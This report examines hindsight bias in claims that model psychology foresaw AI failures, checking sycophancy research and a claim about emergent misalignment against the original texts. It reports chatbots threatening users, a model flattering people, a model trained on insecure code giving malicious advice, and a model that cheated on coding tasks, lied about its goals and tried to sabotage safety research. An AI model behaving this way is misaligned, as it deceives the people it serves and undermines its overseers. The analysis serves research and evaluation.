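# Hindsight bias and selective crediting when judging whether model psychology foresaw AI failures

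## What it means to say that a failure was foreseen

After an AI system fails, in public or in the laboratory, people sometimes point to earlier writing that seems to have predicted the failure. In March 2026 RogerDearnaley, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), argued that simulator theory had made emergent misalignment obvious more than a year ahead. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Simulator theory, which the writer Janus set out in 2022, is the view that a language model simulates the characters and processes behind its training text.

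The argument may be right, but its author made it after learning how the experiments had turned out, and "obvious" could be read as a strong claim or a very weak one.

### What model psychology studies

A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of text to predict how text will continue. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a model fresh from this stage has no default personality and imitates the author of whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further, until it plays one character nearly all the time, usually a friendly and mild-mannered assistant. Researchers call such a character a persona, and models sometimes depart from it. In 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot encouraged the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. A year later a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that he or she disliked its new name, "SupremacyAGI",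 and the legal duty to worship it, both of which were made up. Copilot's replies adopted the role, and when other users tried the same message and pushed back, the replies threatened them with torture and death.

Model psychology is the study of language models through their behaviour, dispositions, self-descriptions and personas, in terms borrowed from psychology. *Large Language Model Psychology*, a series of forum posts, presented it as a new research agenda within alignment, with a behavioural approach. *Preface to the Sequence on LLM Psychology* compared interpretability, which tries to read a model's internal workings directly, to neuroscience, which builds up from the parts, and called for a psychology that would work from the top down. The name has never been very settled, and in the discussion around the series its author dropped "model psychology" as too vague. A reader there had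 also objected that personas were only part of the subject, since a model's mistakes can reveal something about how it computes its predictions even where no character is involved.

Academic researchers have studied the same thing with existing tools from psychology. The studies that *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) cites include one that ran experiments from developmental psychology on Google's LaMDA model and another that built a framework for measuring personality traits in language models.

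Self-descriptions need more care than behaviour, because a model can describe itself simply by repeating its training text. Owain Evans, who leads research at the non-profit Truthful AI, described one way around this problem in an interview with Daniel Filan. His group trained a model, A, to predict properties of its own answers to unusual questions, such as whether it would continue a random string of digits with an odd or an even number. They trained a different model, B, on the same records of A's answers. If A then predicts itself better than B predicts A on new kinds of task, A presumably has some access to itself that an outside observer lacks. Evans said that models were really bad at the task without the special training. He cared about this partly for safety, because a model that had picked up an unintended goal, such as pleasing the user at the expense of truth, might report it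 if asked.

Model psychologists are a small share of the people who warn about AI failures. Many AI safety writers base their warnings on other grounds, such as general arguments about what training rewards, and never discuss personas or dispositions. When one of those warnings comes true, the credit belongs to the argument behind it, and model psychology shouldn't get credit merely because the system that failed was a language model.

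### Which statements are predictions

Model psychology produces measured behaviours, proposed mechanisms, general theories and warnings. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) contains examples of all four. In it, Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe how they and others at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, think about AI assistants.

In one reported measurement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question about why humans crave sugar with phrases like "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as though it had a body. This record of past behaviour becomes a prediction only if someone adds that the next model will do the same. Such a prediction is the easiest kind to make, because it assumes only that things will stay as they were.

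The proposed mechanism comes from Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that appears to encode being an AI assistant. When the researchers pushed the activity the opposite way, the models seemed to stop identifying as assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, shifted the activity the same way without intervention. This supports a conditional prediction that a model is likely to behave less like an assistant if a conversation shifts its activity that way. It does not predict how many users hold such conversations or whether anyone comes to harm.

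The general theory is the persona selection model, which holds that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To make a prediction with it, one asks what sort of character would give a certain answer to a certain request, then expects training on that answer to make the Assistant more like that character. Choosing the character takes judgement, so two people who both accept the theory could name different ones, and after the experiment it is easy to misremember having had the right one in mind.

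Marks and colleagues write that the theory "predicts" emergent misalignment, a year after other researchers had published it. Philosophers of science would call this accommodation, because the theory fits a result its proponents already knew. Accommodation has some value, since many theories can't fit the known results, but it isn't foresight. In the same document, Marks and colleagues also make a prediction about developers who want a model to keep its hidden instructions private. They argue that training the model to claim ignorance of the instructions will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general, so training it to decline openly is better. This counts as a prediction because it specifies an action and its result, and anyone with a model to train could show it to be wrong.

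Some results seem to count against the theory, such as a capable model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", a mistake few human characters would make. Marks and colleagues attribute these results to the limited abilities of the underlying model, which is trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly. They may well be correct, but each allowance of this kind makes the theory compatible with more outcomes, and a theory compatible with either outcome has foreseen neither. They also say it is unclear whether the theory predicts anything about whether models will come to reason in a private language that people can't read. Saying so is much more useful to someone who later scores the theory than hinting at both answers.

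The last case is a warning. Marks and colleagues write that if the Assistant believes it has been mistreated, the model might portray it as resentful, and that this "could" lead to an AI assistant sabotaging its developer out of revenge. Because they wrote "could", no outcome can contradict the warning. Such a warning can be an excellent reason to take precautions, even if it never comes true. To count as a prediction, it would need a likelihood, a date and a resolution criterion (a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true).

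### Four senses of "foresaw"

Even among real predictions, "she foresaw it" can describe several different achievements. Suppose a writer had made one of the following claims some months before the Copilot episode.

- A chatbot will drop its assistant persona and threaten the people using it. This names the phenomenon.
- Chatbots will do this because the model plays whatever character the text in front of it implies, so a message that presupposes a tyrant will get a tyrant's reply. This names the cause.
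- Such replies will turn up in a stated share of conversations. This estimates the frequency.
- It will happen to Microsoft's Copilot, early in 2024. This gives the time and the system.

None of these implies the others. A person could predict the phenomenon from the Bing episode alone, without knowing the cause, by assuming it would happen again. Someone could also fully understand the cause without thinking of that particular message. Counting past cases and assuming the rate will hold can give the right frequency without any theory. Different people also need different information. An engineer who has to repair the fault needs to know the cause, while a manager deciding whether to hold back a release needs to know the frequency and whether it applies to this product.

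Within each sense, predictions also vary in how specific they are. After the emergent misalignment result came out, the commentator Colin Fraser said that he had predicted it but was still surprised. According to thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, Fraser had thought that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. thezvi judged this correct but worth only a little credit. That seems fair, because a great many experiments would have borne out a claim as broad as "something else will go wrong".

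Most retrospective claims that a failure was foreseen don't specify which sense they mean. The usual mistake is to conclude from a correct prediction of the phenomenon that the writer was also right about its cause. For example, if a writer said that chatbots would turn nasty and one did, the writer's theory of why they turn nasty is assumed to be sound. The episode confirms the theory only if rival explanations, including the ordinary one that new software has faults, would have led people to expect something else.

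### Hindsight bias and selective crediting

Two errors make a record of predictions look better than it was. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely or foreseeable after learning of it than one did, or would have, beforehand. Selective crediting is counting the earlier claims that match a later failure and leaving out those that match none.

Hindsight bias changes how people read a single claim. For example, an old post might say that chatbots "may behave in disturbing ways under pressure". Before the Copilot episode, a reader might have taken this to mean rudeness, false statements, or refusals to answer. Afterwards, the same words seem to describe threats of torture, and the other readings no longer come to mind. The post's author is as prone to this as anyone, and can sincerely remember having meant what later happened.

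Selective crediting happens when claims are chosen, before anyone evaluates them. Someone who searches the archive after the Copilot episode for words like "threat" and "persona" finds the post about disturbing behaviour, but never sees the same author's posts about failures that never happened. However carefully they judge the post they found, they will still have a false picture of the author's record. A grader who had never heard of Copilot, and so had no hindsight bias, would be misled just as badly if given only the matching posts.

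Hindsight bias and selective crediting need different remedies. Recording the judgement before the outcome helps against hindsight bias, as does having the old text read by people who don't know the outcome. Neither step addresses selective crediting, which requires a complete list of the author's claims. A grader with that list can still read each claim too generously. In practice the two errors reinforce each other, because a grader who knows the outcome also knows which terms to search for.

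Janus, whose own theory stood to gain from the emergent misalignment result, harshly criticized people who called it unsurprising. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, Janus asked why they had never mentioned it before and remarked that claims of obviousness after the fact far outnumber predictions. Any of these people may still have been right about what they had expected, since people hold many expectations that they never write down. But others can't give credit for an expectation that left no trace, because they can't tell it apart from one that formed on reading the result.

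### The fourfold table

Sorting the cases by whether anyone warned of the failure and whether it happened makes both errors easier to see. Each letter stands for the number of cases in its cell.

| | Failure observed | No failure observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Warning given | Hit (*a*) | Unrealised warning (*b*) |
| No warning given | Unforeseen failure (*c*) | No warning and no failure (*d*) |

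A hit is a claim made before a failure that meets a stated standard for having predicted it. People who praise predictions in retrospect usually consider only hits, because they start from a failure and stop once they find an earlier warning. But anyone can get hits by warning of enough things, and a writer who had predicted every conceivable misbehaviour would have a hit for each one that occurred.

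Warnings carry information about what will fail only if the things warned of happened more often than the things nobody warned of. The share that happened is *a*/(*a* + *b*) in the first group and *c*/(*c* + *d*) in the second. The number of hits, *a*, can't settle the comparison however large it is, because the comparison also depends on *b*, *c* and *d*. The share of failures that were warned of, *a*/(*a* + *c*), is a separate measure, and a cautious writer who seldom gives warnings may do well on the first comparison and poorly on this measure.

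Hindsight bias leads people to count a failure as foreseen when no claim predicted it, because they read a vague sentence too generously. Selective crediting means counting only the successful predictions and ignoring the other cases, without changing how any case is classified.

The table is hard to fill in honestly. The failures that no one predicted and that never occurred are endless, so *d* has a value only if someone first decides which possible failures to consider. The right-hand column is correct only as of the scoring date, because a warning that has not come true may still do so. A warning may also have failed to come true because a developer acted on it. The top row depends heavily on whose warnings count. One author's posts contain only a few warnings, but a whole community has probably warned of nearly everything over several years, so someone who widens the group after a failure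 can reliably find a warning that matches it.

Base rates also matter. A base rate is how often failures of a given kind occur, whether or not anyone warned of them. After the Bing episode, a warning that some other chatbot would one day slip out of its persona would have come true within about a year, but any newspaper reader might have guessed the same.

### What depends on the answer

Few of the people who act on warnings about AI can check the technical argument for themselves, so they have to decide whose next warning to trust by looking at who has been right before. Funders choosing between research programmes are in much the same position. If credit goes to anyone who can find a matching sentence in their past writing after each failure, it will tend to go to people who write a lot and write vaguely, and someone who made a few exact predictions, one or two of them wrong, will look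 worse by comparison. But people who have learned to dismiss every claim of foresight as hindsight will dismiss the sound ones too.

Marks and colleagues use their theory to advise AI developers. Among other things, they recommend adding stories of admirable AIs to the training text and generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. Tice and colleagues tested the first idea directly and found that more descriptions of well-behaved AIs in the training text led to better behaviour in the finished assistant. The advice about moral status depends much more on the theory, and so on how credible one finds the theory.

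Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much of the research describing AI misbehaviour in human terms, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), needs stronger evidence before it can support decisions about releasing or regulating models. They complain, among other things, that the concepts are ambiguous, which leads researchers to read too much into what a model does. The same ambiguity affects predictions. If a writer warns of "deception" without saying what would count, anyone can later cite a false answer, a concealed plan or a clumsy excuse as the failure the writer foresaw.

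## What experiments show about judging foresight after the fact

Psychologists have measured hindsight bias since the 1970s, mostly by asking students about wars, state visits and general knowledge. Anyone who reads an old forum post after a chatbot has misbehaved is doing much the same task and probably makes some of the same mistakes, although the studies did not involve AI safety writers, model psychologists or questions about AI.

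### A war with four possible endings

The classic experiment used a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on the war and four ways it might have ended. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, with a different ending for each group, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

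Students who read about the war between the British and the Gurkhas without learning its outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory, which never happened, got 21% from students told no outcome and 38% from those told that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran this design six times using four events (the others were a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy), which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, people rated an outcome as more likely if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told roughly doubled the odds they gave, and the effect was strongest for the outcomes that had seemed least likely. With doubled odds, someone who would have given an event a 30% chance beforehand gives it about 46% afterwards.

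Students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, including that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one run, those who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. In two of the runs, Fischhoff asked how much people had relied on the passage itself, and those who knew an ending had relied more on outside knowledge. Similarly, someone who reads a long post after the Copilot episode may give more weight to its one sentence about personas and may fill in details that aren't in the post.

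Raising an estimate after the event can be reasonable. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four wars and then learns that they won a fifth. That judge should now rate their chances higher. Similarly, a researcher who learns that one narrow kind of bad training made a model behave badly in general should consider that outcome more likely in future. The mistake is to believe that one would have expected it beforehand.

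Fischhoff tested for that mistake in two further experiments. He told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The gap was still 9.2 points, not reliably smaller than the original 10.8. Then he asked 94 others to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. This last result matters most for judging other people, because deciding whether "anyone could have seen it coming" requires the same kind of guess about what others thought.

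### Misremembered forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memory of their own predictions in *I Knew It Would Happen*, an early version of a paper published the next year. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

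About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical answers. Based on those lines, a student who had first given an outcome a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if they believed it had happened, and about 20% if they believed it hadn't.

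That asymmetry appeared throughout the results. Only 57% of people lowered their remembered estimates for events they thought had not happened, which is close to chance. If people who write warnings about AI are like these students, an honest author would remember the warnings that came true as bolder than they were, and remember the others about accurately.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

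The Gurkha study used what researchers call the hypothetical design, which compares people who know an outcome with people who don't. This design works even where nobody recorded a forecast, but it can only show that a group is biased. The Nixon study used the memory design, which compares the answer a person remembers giving with the one they gave. It can show an individual's error, but only if someone kept the original answer.

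Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe three components of hindsight bias that can occur separately: distorted memory of an earlier judgement, a feeling of inevitability (the sense that the event was bound to happen), and a feeling of foreseeability (the belief that one saw it coming). For example, someone can think that a model was bound to turn nasty while admitting they had no idea it would.

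Their own experiment measured the components of hindsight bias separately. They played 16 everyday stories, about topics such as health, family and travel, to 46 younger and 45 older adults, who rated each story before and after hearing how it ended. Once people knew the endings, their ratings of foreseeability fell by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale and their ratings of inevitability fell by 8.5 points, the reverse of the usual bias. But the same people remembered their earlier expectations as 7.2 points closer to what had happened than they really were, and this error was larger among the older adults. So people can feel surprised by an event and still remember having expected it more than they did.

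Bad endings produced the larger reversals. Groß and Bayen think this may be because the stories didn't explain their endings and the listeners had mostly expected things to go well. They also considered self-protection, since people who may be to blame for a bad result have a reason to see it as unforeseeable. In their data, however, feelings about the endings were almost unrelated to the bias.

Some other work shows more clearly that motive affects hindsight bias. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* (Li, Guo and Hwang, 2025) describes an earlier study in which MBA students showed hindsight bias about their own team's successes and a competing team's failures, but not about their own failures or the competitor's successes. If AI researchers behave similarly, people whose theory is supported by a failure will tend to find it foreseeable, and the company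 whose product failed will tend to say that nobody could have known. The effect may be slight, though. Li and colleagues tested 84 university soccer players, and four days after a match the winners remembered being only about one point more confident of victory than they had said they were.

### How large the bias is

Psychologists usually give the size of such an effect as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.60, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome has about a two in three chance of giving it a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. With no effect, the chance would be one in two.

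FORRT's online atlas of replications lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study on its page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know, with 890 participants and found an average *d* of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment in a preregistered study of 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a *d* of only 0.12, with a range of uncertainty from 0.07 to 0.37. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed. Like Seda and colleagues' study, it added measures of depressive symptoms, and its abstract reports the result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent.

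Hindsight bias seems to be real but moderate, and to vary with the people and the material. It can tip a borderline judgement about whether an old claim predicted a failure, but it is too small to explain every case in which somebody claims to have foreseen one, and some of those people presumably did foresee the failure.

### Research results that look obvious

The closest laboratory match to this report's subject is Slovic and Fischhoff's study of how people react to scientific findings, *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises* (1977). They accepted that scientists can't do much about an outsider who finds a topic unimportant, but thought there might be grounds for an argument if the outsider makes the familiar complaint that the result was so predictable that the study was unnecessary.

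*Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study in which participants read descriptions of experiments. In one, researchers injected a female rat with blood from a mother rat to see whether she would start to behave like a mother. In another, researchers treated a hurricane with a chemical that could strengthen or weaken it. Some participants learned the actual result, while others only imagined it as a possibility. Those who knew the result found it less surprising and thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the experiment. Since the other group had imagined the same result, ordinary learning from evidence doesn't obviously explain the difference.

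Chen and colleagues also repeated this study. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that, among 608 people, the average *d* for judgements about future repetitions was 0.40. Those judgements matter for assessing theories as well as for giving credit. A reader who learns that one group of researchers produced emergent misalignment may be too confident that it will appear in other models and with other kinds of training, and so may overestimate the support for the theory that seems to explain it.

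People can find a result and its opposite equally obvious. In *How Justified is the "Obvious" Reaction?* (Baratz, 1983), students read supposed findings, such as that regular churchgoers have more children than people who seldom go, or that they have fewer. Whichever version they rated, most students said they would have predicted it. Feeling that a finding was obvious is therefore very poor evidence that one would have predicted it.

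Explanations seem to strengthen the feeling that a result was obvious. In a study by Wong that Munnich and colleagues describe, people read about 12 experiments on teaching methods, with either the real result or the reverse. They found a result more obvious when it came with an explanation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to credit a general theory after the event, because such theories supply explanations. Simulator theory, for example, gives a reason why narrow bad training should produce a generally bad character. A reader who knows that reason may then find the result obvious, whether or not anyone could have derived it from the theory beforehand.

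Munnich and colleagues' own two experiments found much less bias. They gave 112 online workers, and later 166 psychology students, short accounts of four published studies on topics such as television and language delay. Participants got either no result, the result alone, or the result with an explanation. Among the online workers, those who didn't already know a result were the most surprised by it in all four cases, but the difference was statistically reliable in only one. The students showed no reliable difference in surprise. Everyone in both experiments had to explain how the study could have turned out differently before rating their surprise. The researchers suspect that this exercise removed the bias, but they couldn't test this because they had no comparison group that skipped it.

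### Setting a known outcome aside

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of people who watched a Super Bowl, in which instruction about the bias failed to protect them. In Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, 90 participants read a description of the bias and still showed it. They judged scenarios from Slovic and Fischhoff, including the hurricane, each with two possible outcomes. Participants who didn't know the outcome gave the actual one an average probability of 50%, and those who had just read it gave 59% (*d* = 0.36). When people who had first answered without the outcome learned it and answered again, their average rose to 63% (*d* = 0.52).

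After people had answered with the outcome in view, Salmen and colleagues showed them the same scenario without it and asked them to try not to use what they knew. The average answer fell from 59% to 49%, about where uninformed people had started. This conflicts with the usual view that learning an outcome permanently changes memory. Salmen and colleagues think that part of the bias comes from the rules of ordinary conversation. On their account, people assume that an outcome is relevant when an experimenter states it prominently, and they infer that a different answer is wanted when the question no longer includes it.

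This may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There were two possible outcomes, and people who hadn't been told which one occurred gave an average of 50%, so anyone who defaulted to 50% would seem to have recovered an unbiased view. The recovery was also incomplete two weeks later, when the 64 people who came back answered again. Those whose last answer had been without the outcome in view gave 54%, against 63% for the rest. Participants were bad at telling which of their answers the outcome had influenced, and the bias was largest when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. So an author's sincere claim to clearly remember expecting a failure shouldn't count for much without a record.

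Arguing for the outcome that did not happen reduces hindsight bias more than a warning does. Slovic and Fischhoff asked participants who knew an experiment's result to explain how it could have had the opposite result, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The exercise can backfire if it is too hard. Munnich and colleagues describe a study by Sanna and colleagues in which people listed thoughts about an alternative ending to the Gurkha war. Listing two thoughts made the alternative seem more likely, but listing ten made it seem less likely, apparently because people struggled to find that many and took the difficulty as a sign that the ending was implausible. A grader about to compare an old post with the Copilot episode could therefore write down only one or two reasons why the chatbot might have stayed polite.

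Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, cite older findings that people show less bias if they can recall the reasons for their original estimate, or if they earn money for remembering it. In their pilot study of 63 people, those who had to memorise 50 correct answers misremembered their first guesses more than those who had to memorise 20. The printed effect sizes can't be right (one is above 10, but the study's test statistic implies about 1.1), so it is safer to trust only the direction. If the direction holds, someone who studies a long list of AI incidents before recalling what they expected will misremember it more than someone who studies a few at a time.

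All of these methods reduce the bias in someone who already knows the outcome. Readers who have never heard of the incident have no knowledge of the outcome to set aside, but they can be hard to find after a famous failure, and a language model used as a grader may have been trained on text that describes the outcome.

### How hindsight inflates and denies credit

Hindsight can lead readers to give a writer too much credit, as with the imaginary post about chatbots behaving "in disturbing ways under pressure". The experiments suggest that the reader thinks threats were fairly likely all along, that the words "under pressure" stand out much as the British officers' caution did, and that the reader fills in the rest from outside knowledge. None of these experiments asked people whether a passage counted as a prediction, so this explanation is a small inference from their results.

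The same bias can lead people to deny credit to someone who deserves it. Suppose someone tests the prediction by Marks and colleagues about training a model to deny knowing its hidden instructions, and the model does become more willing to lie in general. Many readers will say that of course a model trained to lie about one thing lies about others. Had the experiment shown no effect, many of the same readers would have said that of course a model can learn one narrow script without changing its character. Either way, a claim that could easily have failed looks like common sense. An essay on the website Read the Sequences argues that hindsight makes scientific discoveries seem less surprising than they were and so "unfairly devalues the contribution of the researchers".

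Together, these two effects make vague and exact writers look more alike than they should. The first helps vague writers, because readers interpret their words in light of what happened. The second hurts exact writers, because readers no longer see how many other things could have happened.

Judges need a fair reading of what the old text claimed to avoid giving it too much credit. They also need to know how likely other people thought the outcome was at the time, or they may give the text too little. Nobody can reliably reconstruct those estimates afterwards, so a survey taken before the emergent misalignment results came out is more useful than any number of reactions collected later.

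The experiments give some support to Janus's suspicion of the people who called emergent misalignment unsurprising, but only as a group. Fischhoff's students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and some of them may well have thought it likely. A group can exaggerate its foresight even if a few of its members remember theirs accurately.

Besides distorting who gets credit, hindsight bias can keep a theory from improving. Fischhoff pointed out that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their theories very weakly, and so find little reason to change them. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence, which could leave people who see no surprises in the past facing many in the future. A model psychologist who feels that every failure so far was obvious will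 miss the main sign that the theory needs work.

### Whether AI researchers would do better

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, and none of the studies tested AI researchers on findings about AI. Expertise could reduce hindsight bias or increase it. Li and colleagues mention a study in which expert baseball batters showed less hindsight bias than novices. The essay on Read the Sequences argues that expertise has the opposite effect in science, because people who understand a field can easily fit a new finding into what they already know. An alignment researcher who has read about simulators, personas and reward has many ways to make a result feel expected.

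The laboratory task also differed from judging old claims about chatbots. Participants chose between two or four listed outcomes and gave percentages. Nobody lists a new chatbot's possible failures in advance, and the old claims are sentences in forum posts, most of them without numbers. That probably leaves more room for hindsight, because a reader can adjust both what the claim meant and which other outcomes were possible.

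This would not be difficult to test directly. Before publishing an experiment on a language model, the experimenters could describe the design to a few hundred alignment researchers and ask one group to predict the result. They could give a second group the real result and a third group a false one, then ask both groups how surprising the result was and how likely they would have thought it beforehand. The false result is the valuable part of Fischhoff's design, because if researchers who received it also said they would have expected it, their sense of having known could not have come from understanding the model.

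## Two claims of foresight checked against their original texts

People misremember what they expected, so a claim of foresight has to be judged by what someone wrote at the time. The original texts are still available for two such claims about language models. The first concerns sycophancy, which researchers measured more than two years before it embarrassed OpenAI. The second is RogerDearnaley's claim that simulator theory made emergent misalignment obvious.

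### Sycophancy before April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had already described the tendency in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short biography that revealed an imaginary user's opinions, then asked a question on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to choose the answer the user would have liked. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest did so more than 90% of the time. Models showed the tendency before any training on human feedback, and Perez and colleagues suggested this might be because people in online discussions often talk to others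 who share their views. Training on human feedback didn't remove the tendency and might have rewarded it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the cause more closely. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4. When a user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, it often apologised and changed its answer. They then examined data in which people had picked the better of two answers, which developers collect for training. People were more likely to pick answers that matched the user's beliefs, and they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Preference models, which developers train on such comparisons and use to score answers, also sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human approval was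 probably part of the cause. It couldn't be the whole cause, because some sycophancy was present before training on human preferences began.

OpenAI explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The GPT-4o update had combined several changes that each looked helpful alone, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and users who tried the new version early seemed to like it.

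The earlier papers do well on two of the four senses of "foresaw". They named the phenomenon exactly and proposed a cause much like the one OpenAI gave. In both accounts, a model rewarded for human approval learns to agree with people. The two explanations differ in their details. Sharma and colleagues studied careful comparisons between answers, the kind of data that usually feeds a main reward signal, whereas OpenAI thought its main signal had kept sycophancy down. OpenAI was also judging its own mistake, and neither of its posts reported an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The papers can't be graded on frequency or timing, because nobody had estimated how many ordinary conversations would go wrong, or named a product and a date.

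Even for the phenomenon itself, the two papers deserve credit for measuring sycophancy rather than predicting it. Models were already sycophantic when the researchers measured them in 2022 and 2023, and an OpenAI model was sycophantic in 2025. Anyone who assumed that things would stay as they were would have got this right without reading any papers.

The objection is weaker against the proposed cause, because GPT-4o changed suddenly in April 2025. Someone who assumed it would stay as it was would not have expected an update to make it much worse. But anyone who believed Sharma and colleagues' explanation, and heard that OpenAI was about to give more weight to user approval, should have expected it. OpenAI's staff apparently did not, since they regarded a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something had gone wrong. Still, Sharma and colleagues made no prediction about thumbs-up buttons, so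 the reader has to infer one, which is much easier now than it was in 2023.

The measurements are still just as useful. A company that had asked each new model similar questions might have caught the fault before release, although agreeing with a user's politics is not quite the same as praising a bad business plan.

Sycophancy is the strongest case for model psychology, but the field deserves only part of the credit. The measurements count as model psychology because they describe a disposition of the model through its behaviour. The explanation is that people like flattery, so training on their approval will teach flattery. This depends much less on model psychology because it is a general argument about rewards.

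### What RogerDearnaley wrote in January 2024

Evans, whose group discovered emergent misalignment, described the experiment in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The group trained GPT-4o further on examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it listed leading Nazis. Training on the same code without the holes had no such effect. The effect mostly went away if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance for a computer security class.

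In a two-part forum post in 2026, RogerDearnaley wrote that this result "demonstrably was obvious over a year in advance". As proof, he quoted a passage from his January 2024 essay, *Goodbye, Shoggoth*. He took the text from the forum's version history, so the date is not in doubt.

The essay compares a language model to a stage where mechanical dolls, the characters, act out a play. Further training adds a puppeteer, who gives the dolls a common manner. The passage is about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that score well. RogerDearnaley argued that the stage has already learned every manipulative trick, because its training text contains them all. He added that a few per cent of the people who wrote that text were psychopaths, and that some of the characters in it were villains. Whenever a doll tries a trick on a human scorer and succeeds, the training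 makes that trick more common. He was explaining a fault that models already had when he wrote that "so of course" models trained in this way are often sycophantic.

| The result of February 2025 | What RogerDearnaley wrote in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| The model probably drew on bad characters in its original training text | Match: the model has a whole library of bad behaviour ready for use |
| Further training brought the bad behaviour out | Match, but he meant training on rewards |
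| The researchers trained on written examples, without rewards | No match |
| The examples contained hidden security holes | No match: he wrote of flattery, false confidence and deceit |
| Bad behaviour spread to unrelated subjects | Missing from the passage |
| It mostly vanished if the user had asked for insecure code | Missing |
| Only some of the answers were bad | Partial: a model plays a range of characters, but he gave no rate |

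Emergent misalignment surprised people because it spread from one narrow task to everything else, and the passage doesn't predict that spread. RogerDearnaley explained why a trick that earns rewards becomes more common, but he didn't write that a model rewarded for it in one kind of task would turn malicious in others. He made that argument in 2026, in his commentary on the quotation, where he reasons that nobody is a psychopath about only one thing. The argument is good, but someone who reads the passage and the commentary together can easily think he made it in 2024.

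Another part of *Goodbye, Shoggoth* comes closer, because it describes how a trait might spread from one setting to another. RogerDearnaley imagined someone training a model on everything ever posted to 4chan, a forum notorious for trolling, and then giving it the opening of an academic paper. He thought the forum's habits might show up in the paper, which could include shocking pictures or academic trolling. But he thought the model might equally well continue with a normal paper, and a whole forum's posts are not a narrow set of examples.

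The January passage also fits a later experiment better than it fits the original one. Evans told 80,000 Hours about an Anthropic experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks, some of which had a loophole. The model learned to cheat, then lied about its goals and tried to sabotage safety research. Here the training did reward tricks that fooled a scorer, as RogerDearnaley had described, but the passage gave no reason to expect the sabotage.

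He does deserve some credit for foreseeing the cause. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues, who looked inside versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned and found a pattern of activity they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the models behave worse, and weakening it made them behave better. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, which supports the idea that the bad character was already in the model before it became misaligned.

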